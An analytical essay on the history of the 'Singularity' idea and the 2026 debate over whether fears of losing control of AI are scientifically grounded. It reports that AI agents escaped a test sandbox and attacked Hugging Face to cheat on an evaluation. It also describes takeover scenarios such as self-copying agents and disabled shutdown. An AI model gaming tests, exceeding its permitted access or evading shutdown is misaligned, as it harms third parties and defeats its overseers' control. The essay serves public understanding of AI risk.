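# Is the Singularity a misreading of science? The case for and against near-term fears of losing control of AI

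## What "the Singularity" and "loss of control" mean

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or direct. Loss of control is a separate scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at enormous cost. Public debate about AI often treats the two as one event. Some prominent researchers and executives say that fear of a machine takeover rests on an exaggerated view of what present science can do. Others, just as prominent, consider loss of control a serious risk within years. How much they disagree depends partly on which idea each has in mind.

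### Language models and agents

The systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first give it an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces, and have it predict at each point which piece comes next. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict the text. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then give it many tasks, score its attempts (for example, by using a program to check whether its code passes tests) and adjust the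 weights towards whatever scored well. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour as a list of rules, developers have to test a finished model to find out what it does.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn anything lasting from a conversation. The only new information it has is the text in front of it, called its context, and each new conversation starts from the same weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, likened current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job." Some products save notes and paste them into later conversations, but this changes only what the model reads, not its weights.

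Fixed weights also affect what "self-improvement" can mean. People who talk of AI improving itself usually mean a model that helps to make its successor by writing training code, running experiments or proposing better methods. They seldom mean a program that rewrites its own weights halfway through a task. When each successor helps to make the next model, the process is called recursive self-improvement, which is weak if people still direct the work and strong if they do not.

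An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of actions it may request, such as searching the web or running a command on a computer. The model writes a request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next request. The loop can run for hundreds of steps without anyone reading the output, so a model can do a great deal in the world even if it cannot learn anything permanently.

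### How the word came into use

Fear of a takeover is older than talk of a Singularity. The British mathematician Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, according to Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

The word comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, published in 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, not a quotation. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Both men would have known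 "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis, the mathematics of functions of complex numbers, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so settles towards none. It is unclear from the obituary whether they meant the term technically. If they did, the phrase suggests wild unpredictability more than a curve shooting upwards.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".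 He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century. Later explainers, including *AI singularity explained* (Shivam), credit Good with describing the singularity, but the word does not occur in his famous passage.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as the earliest printed use. There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, partly as a novelist, that an intelligible story set more than a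 century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

Vinge (1993) made the argument at greater length ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to bring rapid change, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes by letting animals live or die, while people can run the tests in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be ahead of us by a comparable margin. Vinge distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary technical progress. Vinge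 considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would merely be a glut of technical riches.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the term to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of people and computers around 2045. Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kurzweil extrapolated from the doubling of computing power roughly every two years since 1970. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in 2007 that this conflicts with Vinge's view. Vinge held that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds, which would rule out extending a trend through it to 2045.

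### One word, several claims

By this point "Singularity" covers at least five claims, and a person can hold some of them and reject the rest.

Von Neumann's idea of the Singularity is that progress outpaces people's ability to predict it. In principle, any sufficiently disruptive technology could cause this. Good's intelligence explosion involves a specific mechanism, in which AI ability rises fast because AI does the work of improving AI. Parts of this mechanism can be observed, such as how much of the research people still do and whether progress speeds up as their share falls.

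A third claim is that machines surpass people, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary enough that people argue about whether it already exists. According to Shivam, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect arrived. The Week reports that he has also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", so he at least treats the two as separate. The stronger version is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Vinge distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is like ours but runs a million times faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which would differ in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high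 speed, would ever arrive at a human insight after living through a thousand years.

Kurzweil instead describes a merger of people and machines. The superhuman beings would include us, so "humans against AI" would be the wrong description of the outcome.

The mathematical sense is the strictest. Let x stand for the capability of AI systems and suppose that it grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx. The solution is the familiar exponential curve. It doubles at fixed intervals and has a finite value at every date, however distant, so there is no singularity anywhere on it. Suppose instead that dx/dt = kx², so that each gain in capability speeds up progress more than proportionally. Then, starting from x₀,

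x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t),

and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀). With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, the first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, the one after that fifteen months, and the whole endless series is over by year ten. Any exponent above 1 gives a finite date of this kind.

No real quantity can reach infinity. Limits on chips, electricity or the laws of physics would stop the growth first, and an infinite answer only means that the equation has stopped describing the world. Physicists use "singularity" in much the same way for the centre of a black hole, where their equations for curved spacetime no longer make sense. The newsletter Telling the Future compares it to dividing by zero. Enthusiasts most often describe the growth as "exponential" (Vinge himself wrote of an "exponential runaway"), but exponential growth does not produce a mathematical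 singularity.

### The announcements of 2026

Several people who run AI companies have said that the Singularity is near or already here. On 20 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund (IMF) audience in Bangkok that the Singularity had begun, in a speech he reprinted two days later (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*).

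The July remarks came after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk was answering a post that mentioned the attack among other recent advances.

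Hassabis made the most modest claim. His word "foothills" implies that the Singularity is still ahead, and according to Shivam, he described the progress of current agents as a dress rehearsal. His claim fits either Good's sense of the term or the arrival of superhuman machines. Musk's five words could mean almost anything.

Altman is harder to pin down because he has written on the subject at length. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would be Good's sense. But in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote only of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was not the same as a system updating its own code with full autonomy. Fortune (2025) therefore placed him among those who expect a slow "takeoff", the field's word for the moment when AI starts to improve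 itself. In 2026 he again described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Together, these statements describe weak recursive self-improvement on a steep but continuous curve, which is a substantial claim about the present but much less than Good or Vinge meant.

Clark's version is closer to von Neumann's. He based his argument on AI systems that have begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he expects better AI to speed up discovery and new discoveries to make better AI possible, so that science as a whole accelerates. In his description, people stay involved, with each scientist supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts.

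None of the four has said that AI has merged with humanity or that anything is about to become infinite. No one making the claim had defined the term either, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in July in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Marcus rejects the claim outright, as do others, including Riemer and Peter (2026) in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

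On another reading, observation could hardly settle the question. Bostrom compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole. The Long Now Foundation explains that a black hole's event horizon is the boundary from which light cannot return, and that the singularity lies further in, at the centre. Bostrom said that someone who drifts across the horizon of a large enough black hole notices nothing, yet can never come back. Altman's essay and Clark's speech both use the phrase "event horizon", which strictly describes a point of no return rather than an arrival. A claim to have passed such a point while daily life looks the same is very hard to support or refute, so it gives sceptics no reason to change their minds.

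### Losing control

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that part of the singularity would be losing control of the AI. Many people talk this way, but it assumes by definition that a singularity would involve losing control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines "loss of control" separately. It uses the term for cases where one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly.

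Each half of that definition excludes something that people loosely call loss of control. A dictator ruling through obedient AI would be a different kind of catastrophe, because somebody would be in control. The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet the other half, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. It was a case of misalignment, in which AI pursues something other than what its developers intended, since the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. Philosophers' "control problem" overlaps with loss of control but isn't the same. In Müller's narrow form, it is the problem of how people could stay in charge of a system that is already superintelligent, whereas the 2026 definition doesn't require superintelligence. In the wide form, it is the problem of how to make sure that AI turns out well for us.

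People could lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. In a sudden takeover, AI systems act against the people overseeing them, for instance by copying themselves to machines their developers cannot reach or by disabling the means of shutting them down, and they succeed before anyone can respond. This is the version in films, and also in Vinge, who writes about what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. A gradual surrender needs no hostile act. Suppose that banks let AI systems decide who gets credit, then utilities let them run the power grid, then ministries let them draft and apply the rules, each because the systems do the job better and competitors have already switched. After some years, the staff who knew how to do the work have retired, and the systems depend on one another in ways that nobody can follow. People could still switch them off, but doing so would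 stop the food supply. No single decision surrendered control, but the result meets the "extremely costly" part of the definition.

People could keep control of AI during an intelligence explosion, and they could lose control without one, so an argument against either possibility does not rule out the other. Good hoped for an explosion under control. For example, AI systems could carry out all the research in a laboratory, with each generation designing a better one within weeks. If every generation were docile in Good's sense, it would report honestly on its successor, wait while people tested it, and stop when told to. Capability would rise far past the human level, and people could still stop the process at any step.

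If AI progress stopped permanently, with agents only somewhat more capable than today's, someone could still release one that breaks into poorly secured computers, copies its own weights onto them and pays for more servers with stolen money. No copy would improve on the original. But if the copies spread faster than defenders could find them, as computer worms have done before, removing them all would mean switching off a large part of the internet.

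## The charge that takeover fears misread the science

Many of the people who dismiss these scenarios say that the fear comes from films and novels, or from a poor grasp of how AI works, and that no research supports it. They have said so more loudly since September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. According to an essay in the British magazine Prospect, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*.

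### Who makes the charge

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network methods behind current AI. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI killing everyone. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, which LeCun calls "totally preventable".

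On 12 October, Yann LeCun told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover was only science fiction and that present AI was not clever enough to control humanity. As 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also argued that a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI develops gradually and in many fields. In his view, today's systems only reproduce knowledge that people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are awkward for his argument, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software.

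Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, gave an interview to the French newspaper *Libération* on 4 October (Cerf 2026, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). The headline calls superintelligence "science fiction", but Jordan was a little more careful. When Cerf suggested that he found the concept absurd, he answered that it was "not absurd", but a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing far-fetched things now and then, but he thinks that letting such talk dominate the discussion of AI is very harmful to technology, to young people and to the mood of whole countries.

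Jensen Huang of Nvidia goes furthest. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he says there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 and describes predictions like Coxon's as "not grounded in science". In July he had told the news site Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). Earlier, in TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, he said that no researcher has "any reasonable ability to create god AI", meaning a system that fully understands human language, molecules, proteins and physics.

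The academics among the sceptics are milder. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who answered Altman's claim about the singularity in July, give their reasons in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Andreas Dengel, a managing director of DFKI, the German research centre for AI, answered the same claim in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, where he calls the singularity "a long-term possibility, not an imminent reality". Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* lists Gary Marcus among researchers who doubt that present neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent.

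The charge is at least a decade old. In 2017 Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said there was "no credible research path, currently" towards AI that sets its own goals and goes crazy. Lashinsky (2017), in *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over*, thought this about as strong a declaration as a scientist can make. Other computer scientists of the time argued that Moore's law describes chips, not ideas, and that a takeover was logically possible but not at all likely. They also pointed out that the successful systems were narrow, since a program that could beat the world's best Go players could do nothing else. That last argument is much weaker now that a single language model writes code, drafts contracts and explains diagnoses, and the sceptics of 2026 have had to argue on other grounds.

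### Four complaints in one

The oldest complaint is about extrapolating a trend past the point where anything supports it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

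Kurzweil accepted that any single technology grows fast for a while and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. He argued that a new technology takes over each time, so the overall curve keeps rising. But this is a forecast about inventions that nobody has made yet. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion goes further, claiming that virtually every real-world process settles into a steady state where no further improvement is possible.

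This is a good objection to Kurzweil's date of 2045. It is much weaker against the fear that an agent slightly better than today's could copy itself across the internet, because that fear requires hardly any extrapolation.

Another complaint is that people project human drives onto machines. Riemer and Peter use the term "anthropomorphic seduction" for the mistake of assuming that AI systems have minds because they talk like us. Anil Seth, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex quoted in Prospect, similarly thinks people mistakenly see consciousness in chatbots because these systems handle words rather than, say, numbers. The Sydney article adds that models have no goals except those people give them. These arguments count against the fear that AI will become conscious and resent us, but they don't address the worry that a system might pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted.

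The sceptics also object to the word "surpass" because it implies that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are catching up with us. They point out that machines far exceed people at some tasks but fail at others that any child can do.

The last complaint is about how people interpret accidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face in July. LeCun told Forlini that OpenAI's agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that their sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers run untrusted software) were "leaky and horribly designed". Riemer and Peter agree. They say the models optimised for the test they had been given, found security loopholes, and got out through one. They call the episode a gross failure of security governance and dislike the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts blame from the company to the technology. Jordan compared OpenAI's practice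 unfavourably with chemical engineering, where nobody would allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

They are surely right that the attack was not an awakening. Their claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" depends on what counts as the request. OpenAI asked for a good result on a test, and the agents pursued one while ignoring limits that everyone took for granted. That is misalignment, whether or not the agents have minds.

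Bad engineering is also a less comforting explanation than it sounds. If such incidents are totally preventable, then several of the richest AI companies have failed to prevent them. Hong mentions cases at Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. LeCun's explanation is that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Jordan expects more incidents. Nvidia says its new safety platform, which isolates agents and is supposed to stop stray ones within milliseconds, could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nvidia is describing its own product and hedges the claim ("from what we know"), but people can at least test it. Evidence that containment keeps working as agents become more capable would support LeCun's confidence far better than the diagnosis of one failure.

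### Three strengths of "science does not support this"

People who say that science does not support takeover fears could mean that there is no evidence for them yet, that there is evidence against them, or that a takeover is impossible in principle. These claims need very different support, but the people making them switch between them, sometimes within one interview.

"No evidence yet" is the easiest to defend and proves the least. How much an absence of evidence counts depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up by now. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that AI is heading for a takeover. Suppose also that a real danger would have produced some unmistakable sign by today with probability one half, and that false alarms never happen. If there has been no sign, the belief should fall to

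(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If a real danger had only a one in ten chance of showing itself by now, the same calculation gives 18%, which is almost no change. (The figures are invented to show the pattern.) A sceptic who relies on the absence of warning signs therefore has to say what those signs would look like and why they should have appeared already. Socher also said "currently" in 2017, so his claim does not cover the systems of 2026.

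To give evidence against a near-term loss of control, a sceptic has to show that AI has a real limitation, that the limitation will last for the period in question, and that a system with that limitation couldn't escape control. The sceptics of 2026 are strongest on the first point and often don't address the third.

Showing that an AI takeover is impossible in principle would settle the matter for good, but the argument would have to cover every machine anyone could ever build, by any method.

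Jordan's scepticism, despite its tone, is mostly of the weakest kind. He says that the arguments for superintelligence are not credible, including each step of the one he attributes to Hinton. Even if he is right, the conclusion could still be true, and he may accept this, since he declined to call the concept absurd. Marcus also seems to be making a claim about what present systems fail to show, though only a short description of his position in the recent dispute is available.

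Dengel offers evidence against a near-term singularity. He says AI still lacks continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world, causal thinking and the lasting integration of experience. He also says people still drive innovation, because they build the better systems that then help them build the next ones. His article doesn't try to show that these gaps are hard to close, which he would need to do to turn this into a forecast. But he claims only that the singularity is far off, so he has less to prove than the others.

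Riemer and Peter argue from the fact that a finished model's weights are fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and making it smarter would take another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. This is good evidence that the singularity in Vinge's sense has not begun, but it is weak evidence about loss of control, because the model broke in even though its weights were fixed. They also argue that, in principle, the question of whether machines could ever be more intelligent than people "does not compute". If so, nobody can coherently say that AI will surpass us in general, but there is still an answer to whether a system is better than its overseers at finding security holes.

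LeCun uses all three strengths. His claim that current AI is too stupid to control humanity is evidence against a takeover now. His claim that large language models are no viable path to intelligence similar to ours applies further into the future. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) quotes him making it in September at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. In Seoul he supported it by saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports his conclusion that language "turns out to be easy" and the real world does not.

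The gap he describes is real, but he would still have to show that it matters for control. An agent can break into a server using only text and code, which he concedes current systems handle well. His stronger claim, that a superhuman AI "cannot" suddenly take over, depends entirely on progress being gradual. Gradual progress would rule out only a sudden loss of control. It might even make it easier for people to give up control gradually, since no single step would alarm anyone.

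Huang draws the strongest conclusion and gives the least support for it. "Not grounded in science" is a claim that evidence is missing, and missing evidence can't reduce a probability to zero. His remark about "god AI" doesn't justify 0% either, because a system could escape control without fully understanding proteins, as computer worms have shown. To defend 0%, he would need to argue that no system available before 2030 could do enough damage, and he doesn't do so in these interviews. But his claim is only about the world ending by a particular year. Someone can think that very improbable and still worry a good deal about 2040, or about disasters that leave most people alive.

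An essay in Persuasion comes closest to a full argument from principle. The essayist describes the case for takeover as resting on three claims and rejects each. First, the essayist argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so machines cannot objectively exceed ours. Second, self-improvement is nothing new, since programmers have used programs to write programs since the early days of computing, and it cannot run away because real processes level off. Third, the essayist calls the idea that machines will form their own goals and exterminate us "preposterous". The essayist is right that real processes level off, but doesn't establish where AI would do so. Aircraft speeds also levelled off, but long after aircraft had become faster than birds. To rule out a takeover, the essayist would have to show that AI will stop improving below the level at which people lose control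 of it.

Fisher and Severini argue that the deepest disagreements over AI's future are not technical. People differ about whether intelligence requires biology, what time span a prediction may sensibly cover, and what course technology takes over the long run. Because human-level AI is still hypothetical, no one can know for certain what it would be like, even with detailed knowledge of present systems. If they are right, appealing to science is an equally weak argument for 0% and for Hubinger's 10%. Fisher and Severini do think that the heaviest burden of argument falls on those who treat a transformed world as inevitable, as Kurzweil does, rather than on those who merely think it possible.

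### Where the sceptics disagree

LeCun, Riemer and Peter, Huang, and Dengel all reject the fear of takeover, but they disagree about the current state of AI, and their reasons partly contradict one another. LeCun thinks human-level machines are possible and is trying to build them. His company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the consequences of an action before taking it. He hopes these will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). Riemer and Peter say there is no ladder of intelligence for machines to climb. Huang said in March that AGI had in effect arrived, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that the present method cannot achieve it. Dengel thinks AI already exceeds human intelligence in many respects, or soon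 will, depending on one's perspective.

This means nobody can add their authority together, though they may still be right, since people can reach a true conclusion by different routes. If LeCun is right that world models will do what language models can't, the limits he finds in today's systems are temporary, and his success would remove one of the main reasons for calm.

They differ just as much about what to do. Huang says existing law on product liability and computer intrusion is enough. Jordan regards the AI companies' calls for regulation as "theater". Riemer and Peter want guardrails and governance, Dengel welcomes the European Union's AI Act, and the essayist in Persuasion wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that rules designed around "a future fantasy" would distract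 from the power that AI companies hold now.

### The argument from motive

Several of the sceptics also explain why anyone would spread a fear that science doesn't support. Huang told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he did not know the motives. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports Huang's guess that the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them.

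Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require them to report their results every three months. Jordan suggests that an executive who missed a target could then tell shareholders that the company had been busy saving humanity. Dengel notes that Altman's talk of the singularity attracts investment ahead of a planned listing. Fear and hype can serve the same purpose, because investors can take either as a sign that the product is immensely powerful.

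LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po that the warnings are partly a way for companies to appear ethical, and he spoke of "an enormous superiority complex". De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that he worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. In regulatory capture, dominant companies shape their industry's rules so that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The investor Marc Andreessen made the same accusation in 2023.

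These theories don't fit together well. If the companies want regulatory capture, they should be lobbying for expensive new rules, but on Huang's theory they should be lobbying for exemptions. Reading the bills they support would help to decide between the two. LeCun also calls talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use fear to sell their products. And he calls Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

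Some evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. According to Forlini, the *Financial Times* reported in September that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress. The institute has no shares to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. The warnings are also much older than the share sales, so commercial motives can explain at most why a company repeats them now.

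The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia, which CBS says is worth 5.3 trillion dollars, makes the chips that much of the industry runs on, so a slowdown would hurt it. When CBS asked Huang why Americans should trust him, he said that Nvidia's success depends on safe products. Hong points out that Nvidia could also profit from the fear, because defending against rogue agents takes chips. LeCun has raised 1.03 billion dollars on the premise that his rivals' method is a dead end, and Nvidia is one of his investors. Dengel has a small stake too. He leads a research department for "smart data and knowledge services", and he says AI cannot do without, among other things, knowledge graphs, which are structured databases of facts and how they relate.

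A person with a strong interest in saying something will probably say it whether or not it is true, so the statement is almost no evidence for or against the claim. If Anthropic would warn of disaster and Huang would give reassurance in any case, neither statement should change our estimate of the danger. Their interests don't affect evidence that others can check for themselves, such as the records of what the agents did in July.

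Mood, like money, can bias judgement. Fisher and Severini recall that Hinton once attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to mood, and said that he himself was "mildly depressed".

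## The argument that control could be lost

The researchers whom Jordan and Huang accuse of science fiction mostly share one short argument. Few of them number its steps, but it comes down to four premises:

1. People can build AI that outperforms them at most strategically important tasks.
2. Such AI may come soon, perhaps sooner because AI does some of the research.
3. Its developers cannot reliably determine what it will pursue.
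4. People may be unable to notice or stop it in time.

Therefore people could lose control of AI, possibly within years.

### What each premise claims

"Strategically important" tasks are those that give one side an advantage over another, such as planning, persuasion, inventing things and breaking into computers. Many things people do well are not on that list, so a machine could be worse than a ten-year-old at clearing a table and still satisfy the first premise. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He answers the objection that it would have no body by saying that it could take over existing robots, and that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met.

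The third premise is that people don't fully understand the AI models they train. Amodei compares training a model to growing something instead of building it. In his September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he says that we understand only "a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models".

The fourth premise covers unwillingness as well as inability. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, describes former colleagues who feel trapped in a race because they believe less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

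Only the first, third and fourth premises have to be true for the risk to exist; the second makes it a near-term risk. Someone who doesn't expect such AI before 2090 can accept the other three and still find the present alarm absurd. But the second premise also makes the third and fourth more plausible. If AI took thirty years to surpass humans, developers would have that long to learn how to train and contain it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worry that years of progress could arrive within months, which would leave developers almost no time to learn this.

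Some ways of losing control don't require every premise to hold in full. An agent spreading across the internet would have to be better than people at computer security, not at most things. If people gave up control gradually, the third premise would hardly matter, because even perfectly obedient systems could become too disruptive to switch off.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. It is only that control could be lost, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 95% can both accept it. It includes no claim that anyone would die. Chan and colleagues treat human extinction as the extreme end of a range of possible outcomes.

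### Who holds it, and how firmly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argue that control would be lost. Their colleague Aaron Scher put the view more mildly on TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington State, saying that superintelligent AI built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. His claim is about how developers build AI now, and it leaves open that a better method might work.

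Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that it is a mistake to give machines fixed objectives. Any objective people write down will omit something they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever the objective omits. He proposed building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

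Amodei rejects both the view that a takeover can't happen and the view that it must. He thinks people who don't build AI underestimate how often a clean-sounding theory about it turns out wrong. He says training mostly selects among humanlike "personas" that the model absorbed from its training text, rather than giving it one goal to pursue by any means. Any of these personas might go wrong in some strange way. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, push a moral principle to a monstrous conclusion, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He calls misalignment a real risk, denies that it is inevitable or even probable from first principles, and says our odds are good if we act carefully.

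Some people who are more worried than Amodei say he has caricatured them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls some of his descriptions clear strawmen. A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei treats single-mindedness as a "hidden assumption" when it is the conclusion of a careful argument. A system could have very complicated preferences and still pursue them ruthlessly. Amodei also says that models become more coherent over long tasks as they grow more capable, which gives his critics some support because what he sees in present models may not last.

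By September, Amodei was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and he also points to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He reasons that a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

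This scenario falls far short of extinction, and it is easier to argue for than most versions because it changes only one thing about a real event. Its main weakness is that defenders will also have better AI by then. Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in computer security, but not in biology, where a virus copies itself while people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine.

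Hinton says he is describing a serious risk, not predicting a particular event. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he compared it in an October interview with *The Guardian* to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Huang had complained a week earlier that Hinton's estimate of the danger rests on neither science nor research, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Huang is right about that. Hinton partly concedes the point when he says we may not know exactly how serious the risk is. That uncertainty makes the bus comparison less helpful, because people do board buses with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing.

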